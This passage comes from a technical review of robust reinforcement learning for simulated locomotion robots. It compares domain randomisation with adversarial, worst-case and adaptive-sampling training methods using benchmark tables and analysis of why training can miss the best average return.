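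The automatic method for choosing $\alpha$ favours values that raise the return from one episode to the next. It doesn't work with domain randomisation, which changes the robot between episodes, because a higher return may only mean that the new robot is easier to control.

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ is a useful control because it gives DR with a single ordinary critic. This value was never the best choice, so some pessimism appears to help even under the new settings. DR's usual twin critics already provide some pessimism, so a fairer test would also run DR with twin critics under the new settings.

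### Training against slowly changing parameters

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* describes another way to make training less pessimistic than the usual worst-case methods. An adversary changes the parameters during each episode but can move them only slightly at each step:

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + b_t, \qquad \lVert b_t\rVert \le L.$$

The experiments rescale each parameter's range to [0, 1] and set $L = 0.001$. The adversary therefore needs 1,000 steps, a full episode, to move one parameter across its range. Hopper's friction can change by at most 0.0029 per step, so the floor can't switch from slippery to grippy between strides.

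The researchers applied this limit to RARL and M2TD3, creating TC-RARL and TC-M2TD3. They trained three versions of each. The policy received only the state in the first, the state with the previous state and action in the second, and the state with the exact parameters in the third.

TC-M2TD3 and TC-RARL also differ in their critics. TC-M2TD3 has one shared critic, which always receives the parameters. TC-RARL has separate critics for the policy and the adversary. The adversary's critic receives the parameters, but the policy's critic receives them only if the policy does.

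The table gives average returns when the parameters stay fixed during each test episode, as in the earlier benchmarks. Each task has three varying parameters, and the DR scores are those already given for the 2024 benchmark.

| Method | Policy receives | Critic receives parameters | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | State | No | 1,688 | 4,611 | 6,170 |
| TC-RARL | State | No | 1,558 | 4,325 | 6,093 |
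| TC-M2TD3 | State | Yes | 2,757 | 5,071 | 8,468 |
| TC-RARL | State, history | No | 2,073 | 4,597 | 6,131 |
| TC-M2TD3 | State, history | Yes | 3,124 | 5,810 | 8,584 |
| TC-RARL | State, parameters | Yes | 3,071 | 5,220 | 9,474 |
| TC-M2TD3 | State, parameters | Yes | 3,282 | 5,443 | 9,537 |

Memoryless TC-M2TD3 clearly beats DR on all three robots, by 63% on Hopper, 10% on Walker and 37% on HalfCheetah. Its policy receives the same inputs as DR's, so DR failed to find a much better policy that was available to it. The HalfCheetah result is the most convincing, because falls can't shorten its episodes and discounting probably matters little on that task.

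Memoryless TC-RARL, whose critic has the same inputs as DR's, does not beat DR on any of the three, so a slow adversary alone is not enough to raise the average. The improvement more likely comes from including the parameters in the critic's input, since DR's critic has to average over environments.

Those parameters aren't sufficient either, because ordinary M2TD3 has them and averages only 1,193 on Hopper. M2TD3 improves its policy against the worst of a few candidate parameter values, whereas TC-M2TD3 uses the parameters stored with each transition, shifted slightly in a harmful direction. The TC-M2TD3 policy update is therefore close to an average over the parameters in the buffer. Of the published methods covered here, TC-M2TD3 is the closest to DR with a better-informed critic, but its adversary still influences which parameters enter the buffer. Training DR with such a critic and no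 adversary would show whether the higher average depends on the adversary.

#### What the policy gains from history and parameters

Giving the TC-RARL policy the exact parameters raised its average by 97% on Hopper, 21% on Walker and 55% on HalfCheetah. Memoryless TC-M2TD3 achieved about 70–83% of those gains without giving its policy any extra information. Having to cover many robots with one policy therefore accounts for less than half of the loss.

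One step of history raised TC-RARL's average performance by 33% on Hopper and 6% on Walker, and TC-M2TD3's by 13% on Hopper and 15% on Walker. On HalfCheetah, it raised both averages by about 1%. A longer history might help more.

Worst-case returns follow a different pattern:

| Robot | DR | TC-M2TD3, state only | TC-M2TD3, history | TC-M2TD3, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 245 | 333 | 289 | 169 |
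| Walker | 1,318 | 2,604 | 2,476 | 711 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,211 | 3,287 | 3,467 | 4,273 |

If a policy receives $\omega$ and its network is flexible enough, maximising the average return also maximises the return in each environment, so the policy need not sacrifice one environment for another. Yet the policy that received $\omega$ scored only 711 in its worst Walker environment. Memoryless policies averaged 2,604 in their worst one, so a return of about 2,600 or more is possible in every Walker environment on the grid. The low score must therefore be mainly a training failure.

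Hopper is less clear, because its hardest versions may be too difficult for any policy. No method in the study had a mean worst-case return above 376, even with exact parameters, and DR with ExpectRL added reached only 390 on the same task.

#### Testing with a slow adversary

The researchers also trained new adversaries against each finished policy, with the same limit of 0.001 per step. On Hopper, DR scored 1,642, M2TD3 1,120 and memoryless TC-M2TD3 2,511. On Walker, the scores were 4,380, 4,078 and 4,964. DR's Hopper score is close to its average with fixed parameters (1,688) and far above its worst case (245), so slowly drifting parameters are a much easier test than the worst fixed ones. This is probably because the adversary can't jump straight to the hardest values.

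### Why training might miss the best average

#### Critic overestimation

Clavier and colleagues also designed the expectile loss to reduce critic overestimation, the problem that TD3's twin critics address. They tested it at the default settings, with no variation in the parameters:

| Robot | TD3, two critics | TD3, one critic | ExpectRL, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,650 | 1,900 | 4,460 |
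| HalfCheetah | 10,910 | 10,360 | 10,420 |
| Hopper | 2,880 | 2,022 | 3,100 |
| Walker | 2,950 | 2,350 | 3,220 |

The expectile loss helped on Ant, Hopper and Walker even with only one environment, so it can improve training without making a policy robust to different parameters. The benefit also carried over to other environments. Policies trained only on the default Hopper averaged 2,060 on the Hopper 2 grid, slightly more than DR's 1,890, even though only DR had trained on that range.

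Overestimation is therefore a strong candidate explanation for the gain on Hopper. But the gain was only 8% at default settings, compared with 34% on Hopper 2 with DR. Overestimation would explain this difference only if DR made it worse, which is plausible because mixed environments give the critic noisier targets. Comparing the critic's estimates with measured returns in each environment would test this directly.

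It doesn't explain HalfCheetah, where the expectile loss lowered DR's average but TC-M2TD3 was far ahead. A better explanation there is that the critic can't distinguish between the robots, which lowering all its estimates wouldn't fix.

#### Short failing episodes

Environments where the robot falls early supply few transitions, and the expectile loss partly compensates by giving more weight to low targets. At $\alpha = 0.3$, low targets get $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ times the weight of high ones. In the earlier example, where failing environments supplied 0.55% of the data, this would raise their share of the weight to at most about 1.3%, still far below their 10% share of episodes. Short episodes may contribute to the problem on Hopper and Walker, but HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, and DR still failed to find a much better policy there.

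#### Exploration

A slow adversary changes the robot's parameters during an episode, which might expose the policy to more varied situations. TC-RARL used the same kind of adversary and didn't beat DR, so this is unlikely to be the main benefit.

Pessimism can also make good policies harder to find, so pessimistic training has no general advantage as a search method. Clavier and colleagues suggest that two of the HalfCheetah tasks need more exploration and that pessimism hinders it. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* proposes that something similar happens in planning, where judging plans by their worst simulated result narrows the region from which a local search can reach a good plan.

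A wide range may also make learning harder, but the tests by Hamed and colleagues don't separate poor learning from the compromises needed to cover a wider range.

#### Fragile policy updates

A policy can also be one small update away from a much worse one. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studies the *return landscape*, which maps each setting of the policy network's weights to a return. It finds that popular algorithms pass through "noisy neighborhoods", where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. A fast gait that is close to falling can earn as much as a steadier one, but an update can ruin it much more easily. The paper also finds simple paths through the landscape that lead to more stable policies.

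Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured the same effect with PPO. They took a trained policy, applied one update from each of many different batches and recorded the return after each update. They then tried a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns and penalised states where this distribution had high *kurtosis*, meaning unusually heavy tails. The table gives the standard deviation of the returns after one update, averaged over ten runs:

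| Robot | Ordinary PPO | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker while keeping returns competitive. Predicting the distribution without the penalty made Walker less stable, with a standard deviation of 1,246. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO had the smallest spread. Jabs and colleagues attribute this to PPO's critic, whose estimates correlated more strongly with actual returns there (0.74) than on Hopper (0.50) or Walker (0.20).

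A pessimistic critic might similarly steer a DR policy away from fragile gaits. The evidence for this is indirect because these experiments used neither DR nor TD3, and the kurtosis penalty discourages unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones.

Fragile updates also don't fit the Hopper results well. If they were the main problem, fixing them should make runs more consistent. But TC-M2TD3's Hopper averages varied more between runs than DR's (standard deviation 274 versus 226), although its mean was about 1,070 points higher. On Walker, TC-M2TD3 led by 460 points and its runs varied less than DR's, so fragile updates could explain more of the difference. Testing several checkpoints from late in each training run would show how much of DR's shortfall depends on the last few updates.

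## Choosing the ranges and which environments to sample

The comparisons so far treated the uncertainty set as fixed. On Hopper, though, moving one end of the friction range changed DR's worst-case return more than any change of algorithm did. Engineers also choose how often to sample each part of the range during training, and several methods adjust this while the policy learns.

### A narrower friction range for Hopper

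Besides Hopper 1, where friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0, Tanabe and colleagues tested a version that stops at 2.0. These are the worst-case returns:

| Method | Friction 0.1–3.0 | Friction 0.1–2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DR | 528 | 3,420 |
| M2TD3 | 621 | 2,880 |
| TD3, trained only at default friction | 400 | 2,840 |

Narrowing the range multiplied every score by at least 4.6 and put DR ahead of M2TD3. The team retrained DR and M2TD3 for the narrower range, so the two columns describe different policies and don't show whether the original failures on Hopper 1 occurred at frictions above 2.0. Without the top third of the friction values, training has more episodes for the rest and can produce a gait that would fail at 3.0. The original DR policies might even have been falling at a friction of 0.1, and retraining might have fixed that. Testing the original policies only up to 2.0 would show whether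 their failures lie above that value.

The TD3 row comes close to such a test. TD3 trained only at the default friction of 1.0, so the range affected only the evaluation, and both scores probably come from the same ten policies. These policies worked at friction up to 2.0 and failed somewhere above it. Six of the ten grid points on the wide range lie below 2.0. If the policies scored their narrow-range average of 2,970 at those six points, their wide-range average of 2,390 implies an average of about 1,520 at the other four. DR's policies may fail in the same place, but the TD3 results don't prove it, because DR's policies were trained at high friction and TD3's were not.

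Policies trained without any variation scored 2,840. M2TD3 scored only slightly higher, at 2,880, while DR scored about 580 points higher. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that DR can have the better worst case when returns vary little across the range, because an average is easier to optimise than a minimum. HalfCheetah is a weaker example, because DR led M2TD3 when friction stopped at 3.0 but already had a slight lead when the range extended to 4.0.

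The position of the default value within the range matters too. About 69% of Hopper 1's friction range lies above the default, as does 92% of Ant 1's torso mass range, so uniform sampling produces mostly high-friction floors and heavy robots. If the program instead sampled the logarithm of friction uniformly between the same endpoints, 68% of Hopper 1's floors would be more slippery than the default, compared with 31% now. DR would then be maximising a different average.

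The ranges for Hopper 2 and Hopper 3 exclude the default torso mass, so TD3 policies trained at the default settings are tested only on torso masses they did not train on. On the other tasks, the ranges include the default settings, so no policy's worst-case return can exceed the best possible return at those settings. The default settings provide no such limit for Hopper 2 and Hopper 3.

### When DR neglects part of its own range

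A badly chosen range can make DR perform worse than no randomisation, even in environments from that range. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, while testing a method that trains a policy against several adversaries. Each adversary adds a disturbance to the policy's actions, and each episode uses one adversary chosen at random. They use several because a robot facing a single adversary that always sends wind from the north can learn to lean into the wind, then fall when it stops. If the wind could come from either side, the robot has to walk carefully.

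All the methods were built on PPO and compared by average return over a grid of friction and torso mass values. Domain randomisation was trained on the same ranges as the grid, while the other methods were trained with both parameters fixed.

| Robot | PPO | DR | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
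| Ant | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |

On HalfCheetah, where friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the default, DR scored 32% below ordinary PPO. The DR policies did well at low friction and much worse at higher friction. When the team changed the range to 0.5–1.5 times the default, DR became the most robust method.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the average objective encouraged DR to favour part of the range, but they also blame difficulties in optimisation. The second explanation is more convincing because the PPO policies received the same inputs and had a higher average over the same grid.

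Ant used the same ranges as HalfCheetah, and DR had the best score on Ant, so one can't tell from a range's numbers alone whether it will cause trouble. A useful check is to train a policy only at the default settings and test it on DR's range. If that policy beats DR, DR's training has gone wrong.

### Updating on a selection of episodes

The simplest way to emphasise hard environments is to sample uniformly and then discard the easy episodes, as EPOpt, a method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, does. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that runs the policy once in each of 100 environments and updates it on only the ten episodes with the lowest returns. The objective is roughly CVaR at 10%.

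If all episodes have the same length, a program that learns only from the worst tenth of them simulates ten steps for every one it learns from. The ratio can be far worse for a robot that can fall, because falling can end an episode early. If the ten worst of 100 episodes last 50 steps each and the rest last 1,000, the program discards over 99% of the steps it simulates. A low return can also come from bad luck in an easy environment, and one episode per environment isn't enough to distinguish bad luck from a hard environment.

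Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, proposed a different selection rule. Their method, MRPO, looks for the sampled environment $\omega_w$ with the lowest return. It then keeps an environment $\omega$ only if

$$J(\pi,\omega) - J(\pi,\omega_w) \ge \kappa\,\lVert \omega - \omega_w\rVert,$$

where $\kappa$ is a number that the engineer sets. An environment far from the worst one has to have a much higher return to stay in. Suppose that the worst return is 500, at a friction of 0.5, and that $\kappa$ is 4,000:

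| Friction | Return | Lead over the worst | Lead required | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 2,100 | 1,600 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | No |

The policy therefore trains both on environments near its worst one and on those where it already does well. The rule comes from a lower bound on the worst-case return. This bound is the average return minus penalties for the size of the policy update and for how far the other environments differ from the worst one. Jiang and colleagues prove that the worst case can only improve from one update to the next, provided that the worst environment's return changes little between updates. The guarantee does not cover the program they tested, which compares environments with the worst tenth instead of the single worst. The program also replaces the theoretical penalty with the adjustable $\kappa$, because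 the theoretical penalty would leave very little data to train on.

They compared MRPO with DR and their own version of EPOpt, all built on PPO, with varying friction and body density:

| | DR | EPOpt | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, average | 2,250 | 1,903 | 2,257 |
| Hopper, worst 10% | 1,254 | 1,440 | 2,048 |
| Walker, average | 2,305 | 1,213 | 2,065 |
| Walker, worst 10% | About 1,700 | 1,069 | 1,878 |
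| HalfCheetah, average | 2,970 | 1,810 | 2,537 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 10% | 1,883 | 1,279 | 2,167 |

EPOpt trains only on the worst tenth, yet DR beat it on the worst tenth for both Walker and HalfCheetah. Learning from so little of the data evidently hurt EPOpt more than the better-matched objective helped. MRPO did best on the worst tenth for all three robots. Its average matched DR's on Hopper but was 10% lower on Walker and 15% lower on HalfCheetah.

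These results come from four training runs per method in Roboschool, a different simulator from the one used in the main benchmarks. Each score comes from a single episode during training, so the worst tenth includes some episodes that scored low by chance.

The value of $\kappa$ controls the compromise. Of the four fixed values the team tried on Hopper, the lowest gave the best average performance and the highest gave the best performance in the worst tenth. For their main results, they raised $\kappa$ gradually during training.

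### Learning the range during training

Mozifian and colleagues had the opposite aim from EPOpt. They started with ranges so wide that some of the robots were impossible, and wanted training to spend less time on those. Their program keeps the original distribution $p$ and learns a second one, $p_\phi$, from which it draws the training environments. It chooses $p_\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\omega)\log p_\phi(\omega)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_\phi).$$

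The expectation favours environments with high returns. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises $p_\phi$ for moving away from $p$. For a fixed policy and a fully flexible $p_\phi$, the two terms combine into a simple answer:

$$p_\phi(\omega) \propto p(\omega)\,\left(J(\pi,\omega)+\alpha\right),$$

as long as $J+\alpha$ is positive everywhere. The program first rescales the returns to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If three equally likely environments have rescaled returns of 1, 0 and −1, and $\alpha$ is 2, their shares of the training episodes become 50%, 33% and 17%.

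On Hopper, this narrowed the range of torso sizes from [−0.1, 0.2] to [0.0015, 0.09], which removed the impossible negative sizes. Seven repeated runs gave almost the same limits, and the remaining sizes were close to those at which a separately trained policy could succeed. But the learned range for friction was [−3, 3]. Negative friction makes no physical sense, yet the simulator accepted it and the policy evidently still earned reward. A high return therefore shows only that the simulated task is solvable, so engineers still have to exclude unrealistic values themselves.

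The rule also gives the policy less practice in hard but solvable environments, which determine its worst-case performance. When Mozifian and colleagues used EPOpt to update the policy, the upper limit on torso size rose from about 0.09 to 0.14. They take this as evidence that worst-case training reduces the bias towards high returns. The higher limit also suggests that the first version had dropped some robots too soon.

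Learning the range takes ten extra episodes per update. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained on a fixed range in tests over the full original range, with some further training in each test environment. Both kinds of policy received the parameters as input, so the comparison doesn't directly apply to plain DR.

#### Active domain randomisation

Mehta and colleagues' active domain randomisation searches for environments where the policy behaves differently than in a reference environment. A discriminator network learns to distinguish episodes in the two kinds of environment. A group of samplers earns reward for choosing environment parameters that make the episodes easy to distinguish, with an extra term that keeps the samplers from all choosing the same parameters.

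The method needs episodes in the reference environment as well as in the randomised ones. It also rewards the samplers for finding environments where the agent behaves differently, even if the agent does not fail there. A Hopper that takes shorter steps on ice may be doing the right thing, but the samplers would still earn reward for choosing that environment again. Mehta and colleagues introduced the method on a simulated lunar lander and robot arms, so it has no Hopper or Walker results to compare with those above.

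#### Automatic range expansion

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube using automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Training starts with a single value for each parameter. In some episodes, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough of these results, it moves the edge outwards if the average is high and inwards if it is low.

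This spares engineers from guessing how wide a range the policy can manage, and training doesn't start with robots that are too hard to control. But the program tests only the edges of the ranges, one parameter at a time, so it could miss failures in the middle of a range or failures that occur when several parameters are extreme at once.

### Predicting which environments are hard

Discarding easy episodes is wasteful because the program has to simulate them first. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, replace most of that simulation with a prediction. In their method, MPTS, a small network learns from past episodes to predict the policy's loss, which is its negative return, from the environment parameters. Before each update, the program draws a large pool of candidate environments and gives each one the score

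$$\gamma_0\, m(\omega) + \gamma_1\, \sigma(\omega),$$

where $m$ is the predicted loss, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ are weights. It then simulates only the candidates with the highest scores. The uncertainty term sends the policy to parts of the range that it hasn't visited much.

The method relies on hard environments staying hard for a while. Wang and colleagues prove that the order of difficulty will probably stay the same after an update if the learning rate is small enough. The predictions only have to be roughly right. On a simulated lunar lander, their correlation with the actual results peaked above 0.6 and later settled near 0.3.

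A larger pool can make MPTS worse. If the program picks ten environments from a pool of 640, it trains on the 1.6% it predicts to be hardest, and these may all lie close together. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier version of MPTS broke down on a Walker task even when the pool was only eight times the size of the batch. Their successor, PDTS, adds a bonus for choosing environments far apart. It also scores each candidate with a single random draw from the predictor, which removes the need to weight the uncertainty separately. With these changes, it can use a pool 64 times the size of the batch.

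The Walker task varied the target speed, not the robot's physics. PDTS raised CVaR at 10% from −69.8 with uniform sampling to −22.4, while the average was almost unchanged (38.9 and 40.4). With two weaker predictor networks, CVaR was only about −41 and the average fell to about 33.

Another test varied the mass of HalfCheetah and measured CVaR at 5%:

| Sampling method | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,118 ± 51 |
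| MPTS | 1,209 ± 45 |
| PDTS | 1,296 ± 41 |

In both tests, the policy could use experience in a new environment to adapt before it was scored, which a plain DR policy can't do. More relevant evidence comes from three tasks that combined DR with TD3: the lunar lander, an arm that pushes a puck and an arm that reaches for a target. Compared with uniform sampling, PDTS improved CVaR at 10% by more than 8% on all three, and by 73% on the lander. Wang and colleagues report a gain of over 20% for MPTS on the lander. These percentages are hard to interpret, because the returns can be negative and a small baseline makes any gain look large. Neither study tested Hopper.

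Neither method needs extra episodes, and the predictor adds little computing time. On the Walker task with varying target speed, simulating twice as many environments and discarding the easier half took 35% longer than uniform sampling. On the lander, that approach also had some of the lowest returns in the worst tenth. Wang and colleagues think selecting only by difficulty fails when some environments are impossible, because the program keeps choosing them.

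### Environments that no policy can handle

Impossible environments affect the worst case and the average differently. Suppose that two policies have these returns, and that the second column gives the best return any policy could achieve in each environment:

| Environment | Best possible | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no friction | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Slippery | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
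| Default | 3,500 | 3,400 | 3,000 |

Both policies have a worst case of 50, so the minimum can't distinguish them, even though D is four times as good on the slippery floor. An adversary that trains against the minimum would always choose the floor with almost no friction, and the policy would learn nothing useful from it.

The average still ranks the policies correctly in this example because the impossible floor adds the same 50 points to both totals, though training wastes a third of its episodes there. DR loses this advantage when some failures score higher than others. Lanier and colleagues give an example in which a robot searches a small platform for a hidden goal. It loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, and 15 points if it steps into the surrounding lava. Most of the possible goals are in the lava, where the robot can't reach them without the penalty. The DR policy therefore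 learns to jump straight into the lava, because searching in vain loses more points. An Ant policy that loses points at every step has a similar incentive.

Lanier and colleagues deal with this by defining which environments count. An environment is *feasible* if some policy can earn at least $\lambda$ in it:

$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda = \left\{\omega\in\Omega : \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\omega) \ge \lambda\right\}.$$

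Their method, FARR (Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning), trains against an adversary that receives a large penalty for choosing anything outside this set. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ in the table above, the adversary would avoid the frictionless floor and choose the slippery one, where D clearly beats C.

The team also tested *regret*, the best possible return minus the policy's return. C's largest regret is 1,200, on the slippery floor, and D's is 500, at the default settings. Both have zero regret on the floor with almost no friction, since no policy can do better there. But training against regret can select impossible environments if some policies do worse in them than others. In the lava example, it produced a mixture of reachable and unreachable goals. Training against regret also favours environments with the most room for improvement, which aren't always those with the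 lowest returns.

In tests on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, the adversary controlled the distribution of random sideways pushes to the torso. FARR generally had the best worst-case performance among feasible settings. DR was competitive in a few cases, including Hopper with a threshold of $\lambda = 600$, while ordinary worst-case training failed to learn. The thresholds for Hopper and Walker were only 200, 400 and 600, all below what a Hopper earns by standing still. The "feasible" settings therefore included conditions in which even the best policy might soon fall.

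Checking feasibility takes a lot of compute. FARR adds three random candidate environments per round and trains a separate policy for each one to estimate the best possible return. To evaluate the finished policies, the researchers trained seven policies at each of 121 settings, or 847 policies per robot. These estimates of the best return can be too low if training goes badly.

Even if each environment is feasible on its own, one policy may not be able to cover them all, as the earlier examples of unstable systems showed. FARR partly avoids this by producing several policies and picking one at random for each episode. That can improve the expected return in the hardest environment, but a robot may still get a policy that doesn't suit it.

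### Parameters that training never varies

Every sampling method in this section except the adversary population chooses values only for parameters that engineers have listed. If the list leaves out joint damping, every training episode uses the same damping, so neither EPOpt nor PDTS can reveal that the policy fails when a joint stiffens. FARR can't either, because its adversary is limited to the same parameters.

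Adversaries that disturb the policy's actions can cover some of these gaps, because a push can have a similar effect to a change in a parameter nobody thought to vary. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this by giving different parts of the robot different friction values, after the DR policies had trained with the same friction scaling for every part. On Hopper, the DR policies averaged 1,636, about the same as the 1,598 for policies trained against three adversaries, while plain PPO averaged 472. The test was mild, though, because DR had already varied friction and each part's friction stayed within the training range.

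Policies also have trouble in conditions outside the training range. Jiang and colleagues tested their policies at lower friction than in training, and all three methods did worse as friction fell, though MRPO held up best. On the lunar lander, Wang and colleagues trained policies with engine strengths from 4 to 20 and tested them at strengths from 1 to 4. MPTS did best, but no method did well.
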